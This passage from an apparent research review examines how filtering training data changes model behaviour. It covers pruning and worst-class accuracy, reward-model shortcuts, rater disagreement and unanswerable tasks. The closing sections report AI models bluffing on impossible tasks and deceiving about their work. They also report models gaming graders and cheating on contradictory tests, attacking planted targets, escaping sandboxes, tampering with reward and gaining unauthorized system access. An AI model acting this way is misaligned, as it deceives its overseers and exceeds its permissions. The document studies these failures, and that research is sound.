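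The theory still allows some cleaning. If a mislabeled example belongs to a common kind, the other examples of that kind show what the label should be, and learning the wrong label can do harm. Removing apparent errors is therefore easier to justify among common prompts than among rare ones.

### Good averages, failed classes

Worst-class accuracy is a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, used it for what they describe as the first systematic study of how pruning affects individual classes. Their main collections were CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They compared random removal with five pruning methods:

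- EL2N scores an example by the size of the model's error on it early in training.
- GraNd scores it by how strongly it would change the model.
- Forgetting counts how often the model learns an example and then gets it wrong again.
- Dynamic Uncertainty tracks how much the model's confidence in the right answer fluctuates.
- CoreSet selects examples that together cover the range of the data.

No method was best everywhere. Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100, so anyone choosing by average would have picked it, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. It pruned more heavily from classes that were already difficult for the model, which preserved accuracy on the easier ones. By the time it had cut the data to 10%, it had removed some classes entirely.

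The other methods were less extreme. Pruning with several methods slightly improved worst-class accuracy compared with training on all the data. Vysogorets and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which using EL2N to remove only 10% to 20% of the data improved performance on weak classes.

They use a simple example to explain how the best average can be unfair to one class. Each input is a single number x, and the two classes are equally common. Values in the first class cluster tightly around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and values in the second spread more widely around 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier picks a cutoff t and assigns everything above it to the second class. The error rates are

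first class: Φ( (−1 − t) / 0.5 )

second class: Φ( t − 1 )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the cutoff down helps the second class and hurts the first.

| Goal | Cutoff | Error, first class | Error, second class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Lowest worst-class error | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Equalizing the errors raises the average error by about 0.6 points and lowers the worst-class error by 3 points. A classifier trained on equal numbers from both classes ends up near the first cutoff. Randomly discarding half of the easier class moves it to the second. In general, the class sizes should be proportional to the classes' standard deviations, here 0.5 to 1.

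Choosing which examples to discard is less effective. Vysogorets and colleagues tried a version of Sorscher's method that removes the most typical examples, those near the center of each class. It correctly removed more of the easier class, but the cutoff hardly moved because it depends on the region where the classes overlap, and the method removed no examples there.

DRoP introduces a method of the same name, which first trains a model on all the data and measures its accuracy on each class. It then keeps a random sample of each class, with the share kept proportional to the class's error rate. For example, if two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 40% and the researcher wants to keep half the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. On CIFAR-100, discarding half the data this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy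 fell by less than 6 points. This shows that removing data can help a neglected group if the researcher decides how much to remove from each group.

### When the remedy removes the easy classes

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) tested DRoP's quotas and several newer methods on ImageNet, using half the data to train a small classifier on top of a pretrained vision model. CCS, DRoP and TDDS choose a fixed set of examples before training, while the other methods choose again as training goes on. RS2 picks examples at random, and the figures here are for its version without replacement.

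| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 84.5% | 20.7% |
| CCS | 74.8% | 0.0% |
| DRoP quotas | 71.8% | 0.0% |
| TDDS | 78.8% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 80.2% | 0.0% |
| InfoBatch | 84.4% | 18.7% |
| RS2 | 84.3% | 19.3% |
| RCAP | 84.4% | 24.0% |

UCB averaged over 80% while getting every test image in at least one class wrong, and it did so in all three runs.

DRoP's failure is surprising because it is meant to protect weak classes. It probably fails because it keeps examples in proportion to each class's error rate, so a class with no measured errors keeps none. A strong pretrained model will probably get every validation image right in many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DRoP would then delete those classes, and the final classifier would never learn to recognize them. Permanently removing "mastered" prompts carries a similar risk.

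RCAP, the method that Hassan and colleagues propose, recalculates the quotas on every pass through the data. The share of class j to keep is

αⱼ = [ √(pⱼEⱼ) / Σₖ √(pₖEₖ) ] × (1 − r) n / nⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of examples in class j, n is the total, pⱼ = nⱼ/n, and r is the fraction to prune. Eⱼ is the total loss on the examples the model saw from class j in the previous pass. Loss measures how far the model's predictions were from the right answers. If two classes are the same size and one has four times the loss of the other, the class with the higher loss gets twice as many examples. Loss almost never reaches zero, so an easy class keeps a small share, which can grow again if the model gets worse at that class.

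Within each class, RCAP favors examples with high loss. This could fill the training set with mislabeled examples, so RCAP caps each loss at the highest value recorded for the class before training. Hassan and colleagues reason that a loss above the cap may come from a wrong label or a corrupted image. The cap keeps such examples from crowding out the others without excluding them from training.

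On ImageNet, RCAP's 3.3-point lead over training on all the data is weak evidence, because the usual test set has only 50 images per class and the lead amounts to fewer than two images. Stronger evidence comes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the largest group has 196,613 images and the smallest has 381. When each method used 10% of the data per pass, worst-group accuracy was 0.7% for RS2 and 68.5% for RCAP, close to the 69.7% from training on all the data. Random selection is therefore not a safe default when some groups are very rare, even if every example left out of one pass can be picked in a later one.

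The averages for iNaturalist count every group equally, so RS2's average also fell, from 83.6% to 70.3%. An average over individual images would be much less sensitive to small groups. In a test with the same mix of images, it would fall by about 0.04 percentage points if accuracy on the smallest group dropped from 70% to zero.

### When filtering makes a shortcut look right

Filtering can also hide a failure by removing the cases that distinguish a bad rule from a good one. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a short lemma about this. RM-R1 is a family of reward models that write out their reasoning before judging two responses. In one of the paper's examples, a less carefully trained judge prefers a list of 11 symptoms of sickle-cell disease to a list of 7, although RM-R1 finds several of the 11 inaccurate or uncommon. "Prefer the longer list" is a shortcut, a rule that often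 gives the same answer as the intended one, "prefer the more accurate list". Only cases where the two rules give different answers can teach the model which one to follow.

Suppose a developer keeps only cases with a high reward. Let H be the high-reward cases, L the low-reward cases and D the cases where the shortcut and the intended rule differ. Then

P(D) − P(D | H) = P(L) × [ P(D | L) − P(D | H) ]

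The left side is how much more often the rules differ in the full data than in the filtered data. It is positive whenever the rules differ more often among low-reward cases.

Suppose 80% of cases have a high reward and the two rules differ on 2% of those, while they differ on 30% of the low-reward cases. Overall they differ on

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

In 1,000 cases, the shortcut and the correct rule would give different answers on 76, and 60 of those have a low reward. The filter discards a fifth of the data but almost four fifths of the cases that could expose the shortcut, so the two rules differ on only 2% of the remaining cases. A model that always follows the shortcut would be right 92.4% of the time on the full data and 98% on the filtered data. If the developer takes the test cases from the filtered data too, the model will look nearly perfect.

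After filtering, a small dataset may contain no separating cases. A random sample of 100 cases from the filtered data has a 13% chance of containing none, compared with about 0.04% for 100 cases from the unfiltered data.

The lemma concerns supervised training data, where a model learns to imitate a fixed set of good responses. Chen and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own responses and also encounters low-reward cases. But if a filter has removed the prompts on which the shortcut fails, the model can't discover the failure by trying more responses to the others. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good rule either, since the judge that preferred the longer list was trained by reinforcement learning alone.

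The conclusion depends on the assumption that differences are more common among low-reward cases. This is plausible when the reward is accurate, because a shortcut tends to produce bad responses where it fails. But if the reward model uses the same shortcut, it will give those responses high scores, and the filter may keep them. Chen and colleagues present the assumption as natural but don't measure how often it holds.

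Filtering can also make a shortcut less useful. In one public preference collection, Chen and colleagues found a subset in which every rejected response contained a particular formatting marker and no accepted response did, so a model could have judged the whole subset correctly by looking for the marker. They excluded the subset, about 30% of the collection, which increased the share of cases where the shortcut would fail.

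### From image classes to prompts

A model's average score can stay high while the model fails completely on one group. This follows from how averages work, so it applies to language models as much as to classifiers, and it is a strong reason to report test results by subgroup. Feldman's argument about lone examples also applies to prompts, but he assumes that the training set is the only evidence of how common a kind of example is. A developer with millions of users can search the logs for similar requests, and so may be able to tell a rare but recurring prompt from a true one-off.

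The remedies are harder to transfer because DRoP and RCAP both require each example's class to be known. Developers can label prompts by topic, such as medicine or programming, and set a minimum share for each, but the same failure often occurs in many topics. A model that guesses when it should ask a question will do so in medicine, law and car repair, and no topic quota would protect the prompts that reveal this. Automatic grouping would help only partly. When Sorscher and colleagues clustered ImageNet photographs without using the labels, the clusters matched some classes, such as snakes, but split others across clusters. Failure types that nobody has named yet would probably be harder to recover than classes of animals. RCAP also needs several passes through the data to settle its quotas, which Hassan and colleagues acknowledge could make it less useful for large language models.

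Pretraining is the main reason to expect milder harm in language models. A classifier that never sees a class in training can't predict it, which is why worst-class accuracy can fall to zero. A language model can still answer questions of a kind that the filter removed, because it was probably trained on similar text in pretraining and may learn the right behavior from other prompts. Filtering is more likely to change how the model tends to respond, as with the lost refusals in Lu and colleagues' experiment, than to remove an ability. The zeros in the ImageNet table are therefore a poor guide to how much a language model would lose, although large losses of ability are possible, as Cheng and colleagues found for basic programming.

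## Prompts on which people disagree

Many prompts have no known best response, unlike the test images in a pruning experiment, which each have a known class. When informed people disagree about how to respond to a prompt, a developer can treat the disagreement as noise and drop the prompt, or treat it as information and keep the prompt. The right choice depends largely on why people disagree.

### Why raters disagree

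*Diverging Preferences* studies the causes of disagreement in detail. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Across the two datasets, just over 30% of pairs were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

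Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each collection and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague or incomplete request | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
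| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference instead of rater error, because factors such as length, complexity and vague requests influenced over 75% of cases. This is plausible, but their method can't fully establish it. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so one rater's carelessness could easily look like a disagreement about length. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

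*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It examines social media posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, in which raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. The highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels as between raters who chose the same label (0.586 and 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some raters highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed. Careless reading would not explain their disagreement, because they had noticed the same words but set different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

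But some ratings are noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes 44 cases in which the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 and up to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The researchers searched only for large differences, so we can't estimate from these cases how often people contradict themselves.

### What a 3–2 vote teaches a reward model

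Suppose five people compare two responses to "Make my speech better". Three prefer A, which fixes the weak sentences, and two prefer B, which rewrites the whole speech. A standard reward model gives each response a reward and predicts

P(A preferred) = σ(d), where d = reward for A − reward for B

with the same σ as in the Selective DPO formula. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the training loss is −log σ(d). This keeps falling as d grows, so training pushes the two rewards apart without limit until something else stops it. At a difference of 3, the reward model predicts that 95% of people prefer A. If the developer keeps all five votes, the loss is

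−3 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, or d = 0.41. The reward model then predicts the split that the raters produced.

Hiring more raters per prompt makes the majority label hide more of the disagreement. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five raters will choose A 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time. A reward model trained on many such prompts would become more confident as the developer spent more on ratings per prompt, even though opinion was still split 60 to 40.

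Keeping the votes doesn't guarantee that the finished model's behavior will reflect them. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and the developer uses DPO on all five votes with β = 0.1, a common setting. In theory, training ends when the odds of A over B reach

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

so the model writes A about 98% of the time. That may be fine for a speech. But a developer who wants the model to offer both versions, or to ask which kind of help the user wants, has to include such a response in the training pairs.

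This explains why Zhang and colleagues found that reward models gave one response a clearly higher reward even when raters disagreed. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels gave the two responses rewards that differed by an average of 1.57 where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed and 0.86 where most saw a tie.

Even when ordinary reward models were trained on every individual vote, a small difference in reward was no better than chance at identifying contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models to predict both an average reward and how much people's views would vary around it. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, these models identified the contested one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. They predicted individual preferences as accurately as ordinary reward models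 did, but they are much too weak at identifying contested pairs to replace asking several people.

### Prompts with several good responses

Some disagreement arises only because raters have to pick a winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept as many responses as they liked. For each of 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, three of the 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses. As an illustration, the paper uses the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. Both answers are defensible, but a majority label would keep only one.

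On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. On 44 prompts, responses tied for first place, so picking a single winner would require an arbitrary tie-break.

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, so the observed 79% doesn't establish that the extra responses represent distinct cultural viewpoints. The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic response, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office communication.

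The study does point to a useful distinction between close preferences and disagreement about whether a response is acceptable. Five people who like both versions of a speech may split 3–2 when they have to choose. Five people may also split 3–2 over an explanation of how to open a locked filing cabinet, with two of them convinced that the model should never have given it. A filter based on votes treats these prompts alike. Dropping the speech prompt loses little, but a safety team would want to see the filing cabinet prompt. Developers could tell them apart by also asking each rater whether the response they rejected was acceptable.

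### Disagreement about safety and culture

How much disagreement concerns safety depends on which prompts a collection contains. In the table of causes, safety and refusals often cause disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful responses, but hardly ever in HelpSteer2. Safety is a much more common cause among the strongest disagreements. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. Some models complied and others refused on 21 of them (42%), and another 8 were underspecified. Only 4% or 5% of ordinary contested pairs involved a choice between complying and refusing. If a filter removes only the most divisive prompts, borderline safety requests may therefore make up a much larger share of what it removes than if it removed every contested prompt.

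Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. The language model that grades WildBench preferred the complying response in all 21 cases, so a model that refused lost points whether or not refusing was right. The recommendation makes sense for a general test, as long as a separate test covers the removed prompts.

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write variants of prompts at eleven levels of harm, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (clearly harmful), and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans then rated the harmfulness of every prompt from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One divisive prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a researcher or from someone in danger. A disagreement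 filter would keep the clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts and remove many of those in between. RIP also removes borderline safety prompts, but by a different method.

Raters' backgrounds explained little of this disagreement. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompt accounted for 27%. But individual ratings were fairly predictable. After seeing 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may reflect a person's tendency to rate everything high or low, but it suggests that the disagreement is not just noise.

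*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different responses. The ranking of the models also changed with the rater's region and the subject. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four.

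PRISM sought out controversial subjects, and most participants wrote their own prompts, so it can't show what share of ordinary prompts are culturally contested. No study here had the same people rate ordinary, safety-related and culturally specific prompts in their natural proportions. There is good evidence that disagreement is high on borderline safety requests, but weaker evidence on how much of all disagreement those requests account for.

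### Four ways to treat a contested prompt

For the 3–2 vote, a developer has four main options:

| Treatment | What goes into training | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the prompt | Nothing | Consistency among the remaining labels | The prompt, the responses and the split |
| Take the majority | A is better | The prompt and the more popular choice | The size of the minority |
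| Train on the distribution | A with weight 0.6, B with weight 0.4 | The prompt and the split | A consistent rule for what the model should do |
| Apply a written policy | Whichever response the policy requires | The prompt and a consistent rule | The split, unless the developer stores it separately |

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of the first three in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response. They used the toxicity ratings to train seven small models that had little or no safety training, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1.

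| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Dropping contested responses removed most of the benefit, but the comparison is unfair to this kind of filtering. Raters gave different scores in about 85% of cases, so keeping only unanimous responses left a very small training set. Ali and colleagues also counted a split between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement, so many of the discarded responses were hardly contested. A fairer comparison would include a random sample the same size as the unanimous set.

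Averages and majorities are easier to compare fairly because both give one label per response. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.07 more than majority voting, probably because an average reflects how strongly the minority objected. If two people consider a response mildly acceptable and a third finds it extremely toxic, the third rating changes the average but not the majority label. Majority labels did hardly better than those of a single random rater, so two thirds of the ratings added almost nothing. The result may differ for models that already have good safety training, or for prompts on other subjects.

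*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on distributions of labels, also called soft labels, because a single label misrepresents an example on which people really do disagree. The evidence that soft labels improve predictions is mixed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tests them on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels did more to change which comments the models and raters agreed on than to increase overall agreement, and the models were still weak at identifying contested comments.

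For safety decisions, a written policy is usually the best of the four. A company can't give a harmful response 40% of the time just because 40% of raters liked it. Someone has to decide whether the model should explain how to open a filing cabinet, and a written rule lets other people see and challenge that decision. Some developers already work this way, and Zhang and colleagues mention policies of refusing if anyone thinks the model should refuse, or of asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The first is very cautious, since with enough raters someone will object to almost anything. For disagreements about taste, the distribution is more useful, because a policy would impose one style for no good reason.

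A policy can also hide disagreement if raters have to follow it from the start. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, raters were asked to give their own opinions instead of judging against a rubric. Raters with a strict rubric may agree more while privately thinking the rubric is wrong. A developer can avoid this by collecting opinions first, applying the policy afterwards and storing both. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset of images and text, does something similar with three AI judges. It labels a request or response safe or unsafe only if all three agree, and uses three intermediate labels for the rest.

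### The case for dropping contested prompts

Some contested labels are wrong. Errors in a response contributed to up to 24% of the contested pairs in the table of causes, and DPO updates the model most on labels that contradict its current ranking. When a prompt is vague and neither response asks what the user meant, a vote between them mainly shows which guess the raters happened to share. A policy for every contested prompt would also take a lot of expert time.

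Most of these problems have narrower remedies than removing the prompt. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects people's judgments of the safety of chatbot conversations. In one part, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label, but kept all the conversations. That left 104 ratings for each conversation, with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity recorded. For vague prompts, a developer can add a response that asks a clarifying question and have raters compare it with the others.

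Cost is a weaker reason to drop contested prompts than it seems. A developer learns that a prompt is contested only after paying several people to rate it, which is the most expensive part of the work. Dropping the prompt wastes those ratings and saves only the training compute and the time needed to settle the disagreement.

It is still reasonable to drop many contested prompts. If length and format are the most common causes of disagreement, a large share of the discarded prompts will matter little to overseers. A vote count can't show how large that share is, but reading 100 discarded prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, would give a rough estimate in a few days.

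### Disagreement and failure are different things

A split vote shows that people disagree about what a good response is, not that the model has failed. If raters divide evenly over a refusal, about half will object whatever the model does. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) reports on models that name the emotion on a person's face in a video. On contested videos in one collection, 62% of one model's errors matched an emotion that a minority of raters had chosen, compared with the 43% expected from the model's usual confusions between emotions. Some of these "errors" are therefore reasonable readings of an ambiguous face, although matching a few raters doesn't prove that the model was right.

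Raters can also agree and be wrong. Each conversation in the smaller part of DICES had a safety label from an expert as well as the crowd's ratings. In 30% of the conversations, the expert's label was unsafe and the crowd's majority label was safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts helped write the rating guidelines and may have been stricter. But if they noticed dangers that most people missed, a filter that selects for agreement will keep some of the worst labels.

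Dropping the pairs of responses on which raters disagree can make the remaining labels less accurate. Suppose a response with a subtle medical error sounds better than a correct one, and each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of noticing the error. Raters who miss it prefer the wrong response. The three will disagree 72% of the time, all choose the wrong response 22% of the time and all choose the correct one 6% of the time. A majority vote would mislabel 65% of such pairs. If the developer drops the contested pairs, 77% of those that remain will have the wrong label, despite unanimous ratings. If each rater had a better than even chance of noticing the error, dropping the contested pairs would make the remaining labels more accurate.

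## Unanswerable and impossible tasks

An infeasible task can't be done as stated because information, tools or a consistent specification is missing. For example, a user might ask what a chart shows but forget to attach it, or a programmer's tests might contradict the written instructions. Informed people would usually agree that the best response is to say the task can't be done. Overseers particularly need to know if a model bluffs on such tasks, because a made-up answer can look just like a real one.

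Infeasible tasks give the clearest evidence on how the choice of training prompts changes behavior, but the results are mixed. Including infeasible tasks in training made models more honest in some experiments, while training on faulty tasks taught models to cheat in others.

### Training only on answerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had the model o3-mini rewrite some of them so that they had no definite answer. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", 7 still fits, but so does 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered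 37. When its training included some unanswerable problems, the same model responded "I don't know".

They trained four small models by reinforcement learning. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and the reward followed a simple rule:

| Question | Correct answer | Any other answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
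| Unanswerable | none exists | 0 | 1 |

If every training question is answerable, "I don't know" never earns a reward, while a guess sometimes does. Shi and colleagues found that this kind of training could cut refusals on unanswerable questions by more than 80%, though the models hadn't refused often to begin with. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

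They then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones. The table compares models trained with and without this change. GSM8K covers school mathematics, and AMC23 is a harder set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable problems | GSM8K accuracy | AMC23 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
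| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

For the three larger models, this small change in the data had a very large effect on behavior and more than restored the lost refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had originally refused 30% of the word problems and now refused 85%. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although its unanswerable training questions were all mathematical. But the answerable test questions were all mathematical too, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on the factual test. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model can tell which factual questions have answers.

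The reward rule may explain some of the lost accuracy. If a model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, whether it should guess depends on s, its chance of solving an answerable question. When 10% of questions are unanswerable, answering has an average reward of 0.9s and "I don't know" has an average reward of 0.1, so giving up is better whenever s is below about 11%. When 50% are unanswerable, giving up is better on every question the model isn't certain to solve. The models evidently learned to tell many of the questions apart, because Qwen2.5-7B still solved about 45% of answerable problems at the 50% share, down from 55%. But the incentive to give up on hard problems grows with the share of unanswerable ones.

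Refusals can't explain the smallest model's 10-point drop on AMC23, since that model almost never refused. The drop may be mostly noise, as the test has only 40 problems. Training can only reward "I don't know" when a model writes it, and the smallest model probably wrote it too rarely for training to reinforce. When Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to 30%, the model's average refusal rate rose to about 90%.

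The questions were also hard to label. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten questions and judged about 87% unanswerable. Training on the rest would reward the model for giving up on problems that have answers. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), so even experts find it hard to tell which competition problems are impossible.

Shi and colleagues added unanswerable questions to a set that had contained only answerable ones. They didn't test a filter. Their result means a developer who removed all unanswerable questions should expect more bluffing, but it doesn't show how many such questions ordinary filters remove.

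### OpenAI's infeasible tasks

OpenAI used the same idea in training GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes three kinds of infeasible task. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware the model didn't have, or were far too large. Some research tasks came with a browsing tool that OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors. Other requests lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete the task.

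The card compares GPT-5's reasoning model with its predecessor, o3. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks | 17% | 47% |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 11% | 61% |
| Deception about missing images | 9% | 87% |
| Correct abstention on AbstentionBench | 53% | 44% |

The two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI published no version of GPT-5 trained without the infeasible tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement those tasks caused. The gains were larger on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks, and this suggests that the infeasible tasks contributed. The gain was only 9 points on AbstentionBench, an outside collection of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions that resemble the training tasks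 less. GPT-5 still answered nearly half the questions on which it should have abstained.

These rates also depend on how deception is defined. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the rate of covert action on one impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% when Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, adopted a stricter definition. Comparisons between models tested in the same way are therefore more informative than any single rate.

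Later models did not improve steadily. In December 2025, OpenAI reported these deception rates for GPT-5.2 and its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Live traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

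OpenAI attributes part of the missing-image problem to prompts that demand a strict output format, such as only an integer. The model followed the format instead of saying there was no image. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was flexible. OpenAI considers some of the coding failures arguably benign, since the model tried to build a missing codebase from scratch and didn't falsely claim success.

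Deception in live traffic fell by almost four fifths with GPT-5.2, but invented answers about missing images became much more common. Anyone who watched only the overall deception rate would have concluded that the model was more honest in every way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes larger improvements. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra and failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often. OpenAI also gave the models very hard or impossible hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system. The models were supposed to leave that target alone. Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise in 1.3% of attempts.

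Astra's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, but OpenAI didn't build training tasks around planted targets, so the result is evidence that the training generalized to an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI cautions that the exercise covered only two planted targets and that Astra may sometimes recognize that it is being tested.

### When faulty tasks teach cheating

The opposing evidence comes mainly from Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an Anthropic post from August 31, 2026, describes a review of the company's training environments, each of which consists of a task and its files, tools and grader. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems that included exploitable grading, broken tasks and configuration mistakes. It returned them to training only after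 fixing them.

Anthropic reports that environments in which a model can cheat, or which it can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. The post has no figures for this and doesn't separate the two kinds of environment. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model then broke out of its isolated test system, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. It had not behaved as badly before this training.

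This is strong evidence that exploitable grading is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about impossible tasks, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for being exploitable, and many may have had honest solutions.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a smaller experiment that connects the two. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, on exploitable coding environments and tested it on ImpossibleBench. This benchmark takes coding tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes their tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only slightly on the SWE-bench tasks.

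Models that had first learned a written set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, also learned to cheat when given the same training. Rewarding them for following the principles on other prompts during that training did not reduce the cheating. Developers therefore can't assume that adding such prompts will offset faulty graders elsewhere in the training set.

It is less clear how much faulty environments contributed to real incidents. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The August post suggests that flawed training environments were partly responsible. A later Anthropic assessment found no definitive cause for one contributing behavior, a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The behavior appeared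 during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the environments directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behavior reduced it.

### Removing examples that look harmful

Anthropic mostly fixed its faulty environments, but a developer could also try to find and delete harmful training examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of doing this before training starts. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data would push a model toward each of several kinds of misbehavior, such as deception or flattery. A statistical model turns the ratings into probabilities. If a probability is too high, a classifier removes the examples that show that behavior, and the process repeats.

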